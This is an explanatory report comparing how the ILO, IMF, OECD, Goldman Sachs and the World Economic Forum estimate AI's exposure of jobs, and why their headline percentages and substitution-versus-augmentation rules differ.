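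The specialists' review corrects some of these errors and may add others. The specialists saw the workers' average before giving their own scores, which probably kept some of their answers close to it. Gmyrek and colleagues chose specialists for their knowledge of work rather than of AI, because they thought technologists tend to overstate what machines can do in a workplace. Their example was the sewing of soft fabrics, which engineers had long expected to automate. This caution is more justified for sewing than for office work, where AI has improved quickly since the specialists gave their scores.

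GPT-4o generates the ISCO-08 scores behind the global figures, and the human ratings serve only as examples for the model. In a test on tasks the researchers had held back, the model's scores differed from the researchers' own final scores by 0.05 to 0.07 on average. This shows that the model can imitate the panel consistently, but not that the panel was right about AI.

### From scores to a quarter of the world's workers

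Gmyrek and colleagues classify an occupation as exposed if the average score of its tasks plus the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores are spread, is at least 0.5. They sort the exposed occupations into four levels. The highest requires an average of at least 0.6 with little spread, and it includes accounting and bookkeeping clerks, whose tasks average 0.64 with a standard deviation of 0.07.

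Under this rule, a few high-scoring tasks can be enough for an occupation to count as exposed. Drivers of cars, taxis and vans average only 0.28, but their task scores vary enough (0.23) that they just pass. Telecommunications technicians average 0.45 but fall below the threshold because their tasks all score about the same. University teachers fall below it by 0.01.

The researchers then add up employment in the 112 occupations that pass, using the ILO's own employment estimates:

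| Group | Some exposure | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| World | About 25% | 3.3% |
| High-income countries, women | 41% | 9.6% |
| High-income countries, men | 28% | 3.5% |
| High-income countries, all | 34% | |
| Low-income countries, all | 11% | |

Women are more exposed mainly because more of them do clerical work. The 3.3% figure is sensitive to small changes in the scores. General office clerks, a large occupation in many countries, have an average score of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10, which puts them on the edge of the highest exposure level. A slightly lower score would move the whole occupation out of that level.

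The ILO's estimate of total exposure has also fallen, although AI has improved. The three exposure categories in the 2023 version covered about 31% of world employment, and the four that replaced them cover about 24%. The average score hardly changed, from 0.30 to 0.29, but task scores within occupations now vary less, so fewer occupations with low averages have any high-scoring tasks. The fall therefore comes mostly from better scoring and new categories. Scores did rise for web developers, database specialists and financial analysts, which Gmyrek and colleagues attribute to AI's new abilities with images, audio and multi-step tasks.

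ILO researchers describe their estimate as an upper limit on the jobs that generative AI could affect if everyone adopted it fully, but the limit applies only to the technology of early 2025. They give every task equal weight because ISCO-08 doesn't record how long each one takes. The scores are public, and Gmyrek charts them for each task in *Occupational exposure to Generative AI*, so anyone who disagrees with the dividing lines between exposure levels can draw others.

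### The IMF's measure of overlap

The IMF's figures, which its head Georgieva announced in January 2024, come from *Gen-AI*, a staff paper that Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues published that month. They used an index that the economists Felten, Raj and Seamans published in 2021, which compares what AI does with the abilities a job requires, rather than rating tasks.

Felten and his co-authors started with ten applications of AI, such as image recognition and language modelling, and 52 human abilities from O*NET, such as reading comprehension and manual dexterity. They estimated how closely each application relates to each ability, then added up the results to get each ability's overlap with AI. An occupation's exposure is the average overlap of the abilities it uses, weighted, like Goldman's activities, by importance and difficulty:

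exposure = sum of (overlap × importance × level) ÷ sum of (importance × level)

A clerk and a roofer, reduced to three abilities with illustrative numbers, show how the formula works:

| Ability | Overlap with AI | Clerk: importance × level | Roofer: importance × level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 0.9 | 16 | 4 |
| Working with numbers | 0.8 | 16 | 4 |
| Manual dexterity | 0.1 | 4 | 16 |
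| Exposure | | 0.77 | 0.35 |

The clerk's score of 0.77 means only that her work relies more than the roofer's on abilities that AI applications resemble, not that AI could do 77% of her job.

Cazzaniga and colleagues therefore used the median as the dividing line. An occupation has "high exposure" if it scores above the median, so half of all occupations are highly exposed by definition. If AI improved until every overlap in the table rose by 0.1, the clerk's score would rise to 0.87 and the roofer's to 0.45, but the ranking and the share of workers in the upper half would stay the same. The IMF's percentage can change when people move between occupations, but not when AI improves equally at everything.

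The measure shows what share of a country's workers are in the kinds of work most exposed to AI. The IMF's economists combined the ranking with ILO employment data for 142 countries and found that about 40% of workers worldwide were in highly exposed occupations. The share was 60% in advanced economies, 40% in emerging economies and 26% in low-income countries. It varied widely within each group, from about 46% to 78% in advanced economies and from about 4% to 46% in low-income countries. More detailed national data put the share at almost 70% in the United Kingdom, where many people are managers, professionals or clerks, and at 26% in India, where many work on farms or in manual trades.

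Cazzaniga and colleagues state plainly that their exposure measure is relative, but people who quote the results seldom mention this. The statement "60% of jobs are exposed to AI" mostly describes how workers in rich countries are distributed across occupations, although it sounds like a finding about what AI can do.

The ranking of occupations has held up quite well. It predates ChatGPT, but according to Gmyrek and colleagues, a 2023 update for generative AI did not greatly change which occupations were exposed. The World Bank blog post *From predictions to practice* examines data on how people actually use AI and reports more use in occupations that score higher on the index. This supports the ranking, but it does not show what score should count as exposed or whether the people who use AI will keep their jobs.

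### The OECD's 27%

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes a figure for risk of automation rather than exposure. Its staff paper *Using AI in the workplace* estimates that occupations at the highest risk of automation, including automation by AI, make up about 27% of employment in member countries.

The OECD's method is closer to the IMF's than to the ILO's. Its economists asked AI experts how far technology could automate about 100 skills and abilities, then used O*NET to identify the occupations that depend on the ones that machines can replicate. The question covered all automation, including robots, so manual jobs can also rank high.

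*Reaping and Sharing the Benefits of AI in the Workforce* (Pearson, 2025), a presentation by a deputy director of the OECD, cites the organisation's 2023 *Employment Outlook* as the source of the 27% figure and dates its employment data to 2019. The experts answered before ChatGPT's release. The 27% is not an update of the OECD's earlier 14%, which came from scoring individual jobs. The share appears to have doubled because the OECD used a different method and counted whole occupations.

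### What changed in 2026

None of the three organisations has replaced its headline figure this year, although all of them have published new work.

The IMF has kept its measure. *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a staff paper on the demand for new skills, still sorts occupations into high and low exposure. The IMF's blog post of January 2026, *New Skills and AI Are Reshaping the Future of Work*, repeats that nearly 40% of the world's jobs are exposed to change from AI. Because the measure compares occupations with one another, two years of progress in AI gave IMF staff no reason to raise that figure.

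The ILO has applied its 2025 approach to particular regions, including South-East Asia. The Thai news site RYT9 reported in July, in *ILO ชี้ AI กระทบแรงงานเกือบ 80 ล้านคนในเอเชียตอ.เฉียงใต้*, that the ILO found 22.9% of workers there, or nearly 80 million people, in exposed occupations, and 3.3% in the highest exposure category. The ILO research brief *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) warns that exposure indices vary widely with the method.

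ILO and World Bank researchers have also questioned whether one set of scores fits every country, which matters more for the global figures. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler used skills surveys to compare what people in the same occupation do in different countries. In developing countries, workers in highly exposed occupations do far fewer of the analytical tasks that generative AI is best at. A language model can take over less of the work of an office clerk who mainly uses paper files than of one who works in a spreadsheet all day. According to the ILO, the study covers 135 countries and about two-thirds of world employment.

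*Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages* (Lewandowski, Madoń and Park, 2025) makes a similar correction to the index the IMF uses, adjusting it to the tasks workers do in each of 108 countries. Both studies suggest that the standard figures for poorer countries, 11% from the ILO and 26% from the IMF, are too high, because the two organisations assume an occupation involves the same work everywhere.

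The OECD has built a new index, which InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* reported on in May. The index compares AI's level in nine cognitive, social and physical capabilities with the levels that roughly 900 occupations require. A smaller gap means higher exposure. Unlike a ranking by the median, the gap can shrink as AI improves, and the OECD's researchers designed the index so that they could update it. It has not yet replaced the older figure. The OECD's *Employment Outlook* for 2026 deals mainly with regional differences rather than AI, as the French outlet Electron Libre noted, and in September a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE (2026), still quoted the 27%.

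### Why the IMF finds 60% and the ILO 34%

The IMF's estimate of the share of workers exposed to AI in rich countries is almost twice the ILO's, even though both use ILO employment data and the same classification of occupations.

Differences in country groups explain little of the gap between the ILO and IMF averages for richer countries. The ILO's high-income group includes countries such as Poland, which the IMF counts as emerging and where fewer people have office jobs. That lowers the ILO's average somewhat. But even the least exposed advanced economy in the IMF's data, at about 46%, is well above the ILO's average of 34%. Grouping matters more for low-income countries. The IMF includes Vietnam and Bangladesh among them, which probably accounts for a good part of the difference between its 26% and the ILO's 11%.

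The level of occupational detail also explains little of the difference between the estimates. The IMF's global figures use broad occupational groups, whereas the ILO uses more than 400 separate occupations. When the IMF's economists used an equally detailed classification for the United States, they still found that about 60% of jobs were exposed.

The IMF's index covers AI in general and the ILO's only generative AI, but this difference alone is no reason to expect a higher figure from the IMF. The IMF's dividing line is the median, so a broader definition of AI can change which occupations are in the upper half, but not how many.

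Most of the gap comes from where each organisation draws its line. The IMF counts half of all occupations as highly exposed, and the ILO's rule admits only about a quarter. The occupations in between employ a great many people in rich countries:

| Occupation | IMF | ILO average score | ILO category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping clerks | High | 0.64 | Highest exposure |
| Telemarketers | High | 0.61 | Highest exposure |
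| Lawyers | High | 0.36 | Minimal exposure |
| Judges | High | 0.31 | Not exposed |
| Surgeons (specialist doctors) | High | 0.27 | Not exposed |

If the ILO had also used the median, its threshold for exposure would have been an average score of about 0.28. Lawyers, judges, family doctors, secondary school teachers and nearly all managers would have counted as exposed, and the ILO's figure for rich countries would have been much closer to the IMF's. The two organisations disagree less about which jobs are most exposed to AI than their percentages suggest.

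The ILO and IMF indices disagree about some professions because they measure different things. Surgeons would rank near the middle of the ILO's list even with the lower threshold. The IMF's index gives a high score to any job that depends on abilities such as reading, reasoning and recognising patterns, whether AI would assist the person or replace them. The ILO's scale measures how far AI could do each task without a person, so work that requires human judgement or physical presence scores low.

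The IMF's economists account for that difference separately, by estimating which highly exposed occupations AI is more likely to support than to replace. In advanced economies these employ 27% of workers, and the other highly exposed occupations employ 33%, almost the same as the ILO's 34%. The match is partly coincidental, since the ILO's total includes taxi drivers, who probably rank low on the IMF's index because their work depends largely on physical abilities. But it suggests that 33% is a better figure to compare with the ILO's 34% than the IMF's 60% total.

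## How the studies decide whether AI replaces or assists workers

An exposure score estimates how much of a job AI could do, but does not predict how employers will respond. Forecasters therefore add a rule that sorts exposed jobs into those that AI will probably replace (substitution) and those that it will probably assist (augmentation). Goldman Sachs, the ILO and the IMF each use a different rule, and all three rules are based on the researchers' judgement rather than on records of what firms did after adopting AI.

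### Goldman's 50% line

Goldman's rule is the simplest. Once Hatzius and colleagues had estimated the share of each occupation's workload that generative AI could take over, they "assume for illustration" that the outcome depends on that share alone:

| Share of the workload AI could do | Assumed outcome | Share of US employment |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | AI probably replaces the worker | 7% |
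| 10% to 49% | AI probably assists the worker | 63% |
| 0% to 9% | Little or no effect | 30% |

The economists offer no evidence for either boundary. The upper one matters a great deal because most of the exposed occupations lie just below it, including the average office job (46%) and the average legal job (44%). With no change in what AI can do, a line at 45% would have moved the average office job from assisted to replaced, and a line at 40% would have moved the average legal job too. At 25%, more than a third of all occupations would have counted as replaced. At 10%, the figures would have been 70% replaced and none assisted.

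The rule can also give the wrong answer for a particular workplace. If AI did 46% of the work of ten clerks, Hatzius and colleagues at Goldman would count all ten as assisted, but an office that found no more work for them would need only five or six. The economists accept this in general terms, writing that the final effect depends on how demand for labour responds when AI saves part of the hours in most jobs.

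Goldman's economists then used the illustration as an input to a forecast. They expected generative AI to add about 1.5 percentage points a year to the growth of American output per hour, assuming that it would displace 7% of workers and that most of them would find slightly less productive jobs. The forecast gain was 1.2 points if AI displaced nobody and 2.4 points if it displaced many more workers.

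For India, the bank gives ranges instead of single figures. *Gen-AI Impact on India Jobs* (2026) estimates that generative AI could substitute for 8–12% of jobs outside farming and complement 42–48%. Ranges are a more honest way to present such a split, but these are narrow compared with how much the American figures would change if the line between substituting and complementing were drawn elsewhere.

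### The ILO's average and spread

The ILO's researchers look at how the scores of a job's tasks are distributed. If nearly all the tasks score high, the worker has little left to fall back on. If the scores vary, she can keep the tasks that AI does badly. Gmyrek and colleagues express this with the average score of the tasks (*m*) and its standard deviation (*s*), and call their four levels of exposure gradients:

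| Category | Average | Spread | The ILO's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient 4 | *m* of 0.6 or more | *m* − *s* at least 0.5 | AI could do much of nearly every task |
| Gradient 3 | *m* from 0.5 to just under 0.6 | *m* + *s* at least 0.5 | Some tasks are less exposed, but the potential for automation is growing |
| Gradient 2 | *m* from 0.4 to just under 0.5 | *m* + *s* at least 0.5 | Exposed tasks mixed with others that are not at risk |
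| Gradient 1 | *m* below 0.4 | *m* + *s* at least 0.5 | A few exposed tasks in a job that depends on people |
| Minimal exposure | *m* below 0.5 | *m* + *s* between 0.4 and 0.5 | Some tasks moderately exposed |
| Not exposed | All other occupations | | Most tasks unaffected |

Bookkeeping clerks are in Gradient 4 because their average is 0.64, and subtracting their standard deviation of 0.07 leaves 0.57. Translators fail both conditions because their average is 0.59, just under 0.6, and subtracting their standard deviation of 0.11 leaves only 0.48. Gradient 4 contains 13 occupations and 3.3% of the world's workers, and the other three gradients contain another 20.5%.

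In 2023, the ILO's researchers named their categories after outcomes. They put 2.3% of world employment under "automation" and 13% under "augmentation", and called a further 16.2% "the big unknown". They dropped these names in 2025, though they say that Gradient 4 corresponds closely to the old automation category and Gradient 1 to augmentation. The 3.3% in Gradient 4 is therefore the closest the ILO has to an estimate of replacement, but the researchers present it as a measure of exposure. Gradient 4 also includes web developers and financial analysts, and the researchers think such highly digital occupations have a strong capacity to take on new tasks.

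A wide spread may well protect workers less than the rule implies. In a job where every task scores 0.6, AI could not do any task without help. In a job where half the tasks score 0.9 and the other half 0.2, AI could do half the job almost alone. An employer might find it easier to cut staff in the second job, by giving the 0.9 tasks to AI and sharing out the rest among fewer people. Yet the ILO's rule puts the first job in Gradient 4 and the second in Gradient 3.

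Gmyrek and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They describe the mix of tasks as a buffer against full automation, but warn that employers may still need fewer people, and that the remaining tasks may form a job that nobody can sustain or would want. They also mention obstacles outside the tasks themselves, which the formula leaves out. For example, few viewers may want an avatar to read the evening news, and banks may hesitate to let AI approve mortgages.

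### The IMF's shielding index

The IMF's economists tried to measure such obstacles. Cazzaniga and colleagues call the protection these obstacles give "shielding", and took their measure of it from *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, 2023). Pizzinelli and colleagues looked at the 57 "work contexts" in O*NET, which describe the social and physical conditions of each occupation, and chose 11 that they thought would make people reluctant or unable to leave the work to AI. They added the education and training each occupation requires, grouped everything into six components, and averaged the six.

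The scores below are illustrative:

| Component | What it combines | Bookkeeping clerk | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Face-to-face discussion, public speaking | 50 | 85 |
| Responsibility | For other people's results, and for their health and safety | 40 | 60 |
| Physical conditions | Outdoor work, physical closeness to others | 35 | 35 |
| Criticality | Consequences of an error, freedom to decide, frequency of decisions | 55 | 85 |
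| Routine | Higher if the work is unstructured and little of it is automated | 40 | 65 |
| Skills | Education, training and experience required | 60 | 100 |
| Index | Average of the six, divided by 100 | 0.47 | 0.72 |

The lowest score in the index is 0.31, for people who cut and trim materials by hand, and the highest is 0.78, for surgeons who operate on the mouth and jaw. The median is 0.58.

Cazzaniga and colleagues then divide occupations at the median of exposure and at the median of this index. They expect AI to assist workers in occupations above both medians. Workers in occupations above the exposure median but below the index median are at risk of replacement. The researchers give judges and clerical workers as examples. Both are highly exposed because AI handles text well, but society is unlikely to let AI rule on cases unsupervised, while clerical workers have no comparable protection.

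| Country group | Probably assisted | At risk | Low exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 27% | 33% | 40% |
| Emerging economies | 16% | 24% | 60% |
| Low-income countries | 8% | 18% | 74% |

Within the advanced economies, the share at risk ranges from about 26% to 46%.

This split is relative because it uses medians, like the exposure measure it builds on. An occupation counts as shielded if it is better protected than the median occupation, however weak that protection is. In October 2023, Pizzinelli and colleagues wrote that the exposure index was "not apt to provide a headline figure" of how many workers AI would affect, that their own index had the same limitation, and that it would not yet be prudent to put an absolute number on the effect. Three months later, all five were among the eight researchers who published the IMF's 40% and 60% figures.

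They also acknowledge that they chose the 11 contexts by their own judgement. They tested the index by leaving out one component at a time and found that none dominated the result. The test does not show that the six components are the right ones or that they deserve equal weight.

The choice of components also affects the IMF's findings on inequality. In the countries it studied, jobs at risk of replacement were spread fairly evenly across income levels, while jobs that AI would assist were concentrated among the highest earners. Some of that pattern results from the design of the index, which gives higher scores to jobs that require long training. It also gives higher scores for freedom to make decisions and responsibility for other people's work, which usually come with senior posts.

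Goldman Sachs has since adopted the IMF's approach. According to the bank's *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost and Those It May Disrupt*, its economist Elsie Peng combined the bank's displacement score with the IMF index in 2026 to separate occupations where AI substitutes for workers from those where it augments them. Unlike the earlier studies, Peng also compared these categories with actual employment, which was falling in the occupations where AI substitutes for workers and rising in those where it augments them. But because the bank and the IMF now use the same index, their agreement about which jobs are safe is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be.

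### Three occupations under three rules

Different studies can classify the same occupation as replaced, assisted or unaffected. Goldman's 2023 report gives averages only for broad groups of occupations, so the Goldman column is partly inferred.

| Occupation | Goldman Sachs, 2023 | ILO | IMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping clerks | On the line: office jobs average 46% | Gradient 4 (average 0.64, spread 0.07) | At risk |
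| Telemarketers | Probably assisted: sales jobs average 31% | Gradient 4 (average 0.61, spread 0.10) | At risk |
| Judges | Probably assisted: legal jobs average 44% | Not exposed (average 0.31, spread 0.08) | Assisted |

The ILO and the IMF both count clerks and telemarketers among the workers AI is more likely to replace than assist, but for different reasons. The ILO's researchers found that AI could do much of nearly every task in these jobs. The IMF's economists found that the jobs lack the responsibility and training that would keep a person in charge. Goldman's rule puts telemarketers at lower risk of replacement, mainly because selling is not on the bank's list of activities that AI can do.

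Goldman Sachs and the IMF both treat judges as workers whom AI will assist, but for different reasons. Goldman's economists rate ruling on a complicated motion at difficulty level 6, above the level they assume AI can handle, so they leave the ruling to the judge and give AI the easier paperwork. The IMF's economists assume that AI is well suited to a judge's work but expect people to forbid it from deciding alone. If AI became able to write sound rulings, only the IMF's reason for keeping the judge would still apply.

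The ILO's researchers do not expect AI to change the judge's job much, because her score of 0.39 (0.31 + 0.08) falls just short of the 0.4 needed even for minimal exposure.

### Which part of the job AI takes over

All three rules depend on how much of a job AI can do or on the conditions in which people do it. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that it matters more which tasks disappear. They assume that a worker must be able to do every task in the job that machines have not taken over. Losing the hardest tasks therefore opens a job to more people and lowers its pay, as in Thompson's example of taxi drivers. Losing the easiest tasks leaves fewer people able to do the job and raises its pay, as in his example of proofreaders.

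Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. They compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had lost, kept or gained. They counted a task as more expert if its description contained rare words that belong to a particular field. This measure is crude, but it predicts which occupations pay more.

Their main example is a pair of clerical jobs that were both full of routine tasks, and so looked equally exposed to computers:

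| Occupation | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Hourly wage, 1980 | Hourly wage, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Computers took over accounting clerks' simpler work, such as basic bookkeeping, and left them with problems that required training. Employment in that occupation fell by almost a third, while wages rose after adjusting for inflation. Among stock clerks, computers took over the more skilled work, such as checking stock against specifications and calculating prices, and left counting and shelving. Their employment nearly tripled, while their inflation-adjusted wages fell. The same pattern held across all the occupations, separately from the effect of losing tasks, which tended to shrink an occupation.

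Goldman's 2023 rule does not distinguish between losing expert tasks and losing other tasks. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) apply this distinction to a job that loses 25% of its tasks, which Goldman's rule would count as assisted in either case.

The ILO's formula also does not account for whether a high-scoring task is the difficult part of the job. Gmyrek and colleagues suggest adding each task's skill level in future versions.

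The IMF's index conflicts more directly with Autor and Thompson's results. It counts long training as protection, on the assumption that people who train for years can also learn to work with AI. In Autor and Thompson's model, long training protects workers only while machines cannot do the tasks that require it. A translator's years of study protected her income while few other people could translate. If software translates well and leaves only light checking, more people can compete for the work, and her training will no longer protect her pay.

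These results may not fully carry over to AI. Autor and Thompson studied a period when computers mostly automated routine work. AI can also do some of the problem-solving that computers left to accounting clerks, so those clerks may not get the same wage rise again. The model also assumes that every job includes some simple tasks that only people can do. If AI and robots eventually did those too, making a job easier to enter would not increase employment in it.

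### What happens to demand

Any rule based only on tasks leaves out customer demand. When AI makes a service cheaper, people may buy more of it, and the number of jobs depends on how much more. Economists measure this response as the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

Suppose that AI saves 30% of the hours that an accounting office with ten clerks spends on each client. To keep the example simple, assume that wages are the office's only cost and that it passes on the whole saving, so its price also falls by 30%. The number of clerks it needs is then 10 × 0.7^(1 − *e*), where *e* is the elasticity:

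| Elasticity | Change in work for clients | Clerks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +20% | 8.4 |
| 1 | +43% | 10 |
| 2 | +104% | 14.3 |

All three offices use the same AI to automate the same share of work. Under Goldman's rule, their clerks would count as assisted in every row, including the one where the office lays off one or two of them.

Autor and Thompson assume in their model that the elasticity of demand is above 1, but they acknowledge another possible explanation for the fall in the number of accounting clerks. Once computers made bookkeeping cheap, firms may have had all they needed, so the number of clerks fell because of weak demand rather than because fewer people were qualified. The difference matters for forecasts because a shortage of qualified clerks should push wages up, whereas weak demand alone should not. The clerks' higher wages favour the shortage explanation, but weak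 demand may also have contributed.

Bank tellers are a well-known case in which rising demand outweighed automation. Gmyrek and colleagues recount how cash machines took over routine withdrawals in the 1990s. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and needed more tellers, who spent more of their time on advice and customer service. The ILO's scores now put tellers in Gradient 3, but they don't measure whether cheaper banking would again lead to more branches.

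Cazzaniga and colleagues note in a footnote that higher productivity could reduce demand even for some of the jobs they expect AI to assist. Judges are a likely example. If AI made judges faster, a court with a long backlog could hear more cases, while a court without one could need fewer judges. Requiring a human to sign every ruling would preserve the role of judge but not the number of judges.

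The IMF's economists warn that even if AI assists an occupation as a whole, individual workers who cannot use it may lose their jobs or earn less, and employers who adopt it late may lose business to competitors.

### Whether shielding lasts

Pizzinelli and colleagues expect their index to become less useful as AI improves. They write that people may come to trust more accurate systems with work that now requires a human, even in jobs with great responsibility. The opposite could also happen if AI proved unreliable or the public turned against it.

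They allow for this by giving shielding a weight, *w*, between 0 and 1:

adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − *w* × (shielding − 0.31))

The 0.31 is the lowest shielding score of any occupation. If the clerk and the judge from the earlier example both have an exposure of 0.8, the adjusted figures are:

| Weight on shielding | Clerk | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (present norms hold) | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 (norms relax) | 0.74 | 0.64 |
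| 0 (nobody minds unsupervised AI) | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The judge has much more to lose than the clerk if attitudes change. Rich countries also have more to lose than poorer ones, because they employ more people in shielded professions. When shielding is given full weight, the difference in adjusted exposure between the study's two advanced economies, the United States and Britain, and most of the emerging ones almost disappears, but at half weight a substantial difference remains.

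The six components probably won't weaken at the same speed. Responsibility and the consequences of errors are partly matters of law, and a legal requirement for a human judge or doctor can outlast the technical reasons for it. How fast the physical conditions component weakens depends on progress in robotics, which the IMF's economists leave out. The routine component looks like the weakest. It is based on experience with older software, which could replace only work that someone could write down as rules, and language models do not need such rules.

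Norms also differ between countries. Cazzaniga and colleagues point out that where trained doctors are scarce, patients may welcome consultations with AI because they may otherwise get none. A doctor in such a country would still score as highly on the index as one in a rich country, because the index relies on O*NET, which describes American jobs.

None of this would change the IMF's published split, because Cazzaniga and colleagues only sort occupations by whether their shielding is above or below the median, whereas Pizzinelli and colleagues use the weight to adjust exposure scores. If shielding weakened equally in every occupation, the same occupations would be above the median, and the IMF would still report that AI is likely to assist 27% of workers in advanced economies.

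## Surveys of employers' plans

Researchers at Goldman Sachs, the ILO and the IMF infer what employers might do with AI from what jobs involve, while other forecasters ask employers directly. The World Economic Forum has surveyed large companies about their workforce plans since 2015, and economists at central banks and universities have recently asked senior executives narrower questions. Employers in the Forum's survey expect AI to create slightly more jobs than it displaces. The executives expect it to cut jobs by less than 1%.

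### How the Forum arrives at millions of jobs

The method behind the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) has six steps:

1. The Forum and its partners, many of them business schools and employers' associations, send a questionnaire to companies with at least 500 employees. Heads of personnel, training and strategy answer it, as do chief executives.
2. Each company sorts some of its job roles into four groups, with up to five roles in each. Three groups are for its main roles, which it expects to grow, decline or stay stable. The fourth is for roles that are small today but strategically important and growing.
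3. The company states what share of its workforce is in each group, and how much it expects the growing and declining groups to change over five years.
4. It names the trends behind the changes, such as AI, an ageing population or trade restrictions.
5. The Forum averages the answers for each role, counting "stable" as zero, to get a rate of net growth.
6. It multiplies that rate by the number of employees who hold such jobs worldwide, which it estimates from ILO data.

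Suppose that 100 companies list bookkeeping clerks. Sixty expect to cut them by 20% on average, 30 expect no change, and 10 expect 10% more. If clerks make up the same share of every company's workforce, the average is a fall of 11%. If the world had 40 million such clerks, the Forum would forecast 4.4 million fewer jobs. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

For the 2025 edition of the World Economic Forum's Future of Jobs Report, 1,043 companies with 14.1 million employees answered the survey between May and September 2024. The Forum found enough data on roles that employ 1.18 billion people, out of an estimated 2.76 billion employees worldwide. Its percentages, such as the 8% of jobs forecast to be displaced, are shares of the 1.18 billion. The International Labour Organization data it used had no figures for China, so the Forum assumed that China has the same mix of jobs as the rest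 of the world. It left out small firms and informal work, which account for much of the employment in poorer countries.

Multiplying employers' answers by world employment can turn a modest difference of opinion into tens of millions of jobs. In the 2025 edition the World Economic Forum expected 35 million more farmworkers by 2030, almost half of the net gain of 78 million. More than 200 million people do this work, many presumably on farms far too small for the survey. In the 2027 edition, published in December 2026, the expected gain for agricultural workers is only 12 million, according to Gibson. The outlook for farming is unlikely to have changed that much in two years.

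The questionnaire may also bias the results towards growth. A company can list up to ten growing roles but only five declining ones, so an employer that expects more than five roles to decline cannot list them all.

### How much of the change employers attribute to AI

The World Economic Forum's Future of Jobs Report 2025 used employers' answers to estimate that AI and information processing would create 11 million jobs and displace 9 million by 2030. That is about 6% of the 170 million jobs projected to be created and 10% of the 92 million projected to be displaced. Robots and autonomous systems were projected to cause a net loss of 5 million jobs.

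The 2027 edition of the World Economic Forum's report draws on a survey of more than 1,500 employers. The Forum roughly doubled its estimate of the jobs AI will displace, to 18 million, but it expects AI to create slightly more than that, for a net gain of 0.4 million. It expects growth in the working-age population to add 11.2 million jobs, more than any other single trend, although only 24% of employers named that trend as important. It expects climate and energy trends to add another 10.1 million.

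The split between causes depends on what managers believe, because companies name the trends. A supermarket that replaces cashiers with self-service tills might attribute this to digital access, robots or AI. Cashiers have the largest expected loss in the 2027 edition, at 11 million jobs, so AI's share could change noticeably if a few retailers chose a different cause.

A net effect near zero would not help cashiers much. For the first time, the Forum has compared the skills of declining and growing roles to see where displaced workers could go, and it found that employers expect 44% of the nearest alternatives to a shrinking role to shrink as well. Cashiers have no similar role that employers expect to grow. Employers also expect 14% of workers to need training by 2032 and not get it.

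### How earlier editions turned out

| Edition | Forecast for | Jobs created | Jobs displaced | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2025 | 97 million | 85 million | +12 million |
| 2023 | 2027 | 69 million | 83 million | −14 million |
| 2025 | 2030 | 170 million | 92 million | +78 million |
| 2027 | 2032 | 217 million | 128 million | +89 million |

Nobody can properly check the 2020 totals, even though the year they were forecast for has passed, because they covered only jobs affected by the shift of work from people to machines, and no statistical office counts jobs by cause. World employment rose by far more than 12 million between 2020 and 2025, but much of that rise came from population growth and recovery from the pandemic.

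In 2020, employers said that machines did 33% of work tasks and expected the share to reach 47% by 2025. In the 2023 edition, almost three years later, they put the share at 34%, a rise of one percentage point, and lowered their forecast to 42% by 2027. The Forum then added a category for tasks that people and machines share, so the series cannot be continued. In the 2025 edition, employers said that people alone did 47% of tasks, technology 22%, and the two together 30%.

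The Forum's net forecast went from a loss of 14 million jobs in the 2023 edition to a gain of 78 million in the next. Employers may have become more optimistic, but the change is poor evidence of this because the Forum also extended its data from roles employing 673 million people to roles employing 1.18 billion.

Forecasts for single occupations show more clearly what employers failed to foresee. Employers surveyed for the 2023 edition, in the months around ChatGPT's release, expected moderate growth in jobs for graphic designers. The 2025 edition placed graphic designers just outside the ten fastest-declining occupations, and the Forum suggested that generative AI might be the reason. Forecasts for programming jobs have changed similarly. The 2025 edition listed software developers among the fastest-growing roles, but employers in the 2027 edition expect 22% fewer web developers and 16%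 fewer software testers, though they still expect strong growth for some other kinds of software engineer.

### Asking executives about headcount

Economists can ask employers directly about AI's effect on jobs, without first collecting growth rates for every role. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed 734 American financial executives, most of them chief financial officers. The researchers come from Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond, two regional branches of the US central bank. The main survey ran from 11 November to 16 December 2025, according to the Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace* (2026).

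The executives chose a range for the change in total employment that they attributed to AI, such as a decrease of 1% to 5%. The economists averaged the midpoints of these ranges. Companies with at least 500 employees expected AI to reduce their staff by 0.7% in 2026, while smaller companies expected a rise of less than 0.1%. Half of all companies said AI would not replace any roles.

Baslandze and colleagues then weighted the answers to match the American economy by sector and company size. They estimated that there would be about 502,000 fewer jobs in 2026, or less than 0.4% of the workforce, with an error range of roughly 262,000 to 741,000. More than three-quarters of the expected cuts were in finance and in services that employ highly skilled people. They note that official statistics might not reveal an effect of this size.

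Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%, over the next three years.

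These three forecasts are consistent with each other. If each worker produces 1.4% more and the firm sells only 0.8% more, it needs about 0.6% fewer people. The executives' answers in effect include an estimate of how demand responds, which the exposure studies leave out. If firms passed the whole productivity gain on in lower prices, the answers would imply a price elasticity of demand of about 0.6, which is low enough for automation to reduce the number of jobs.

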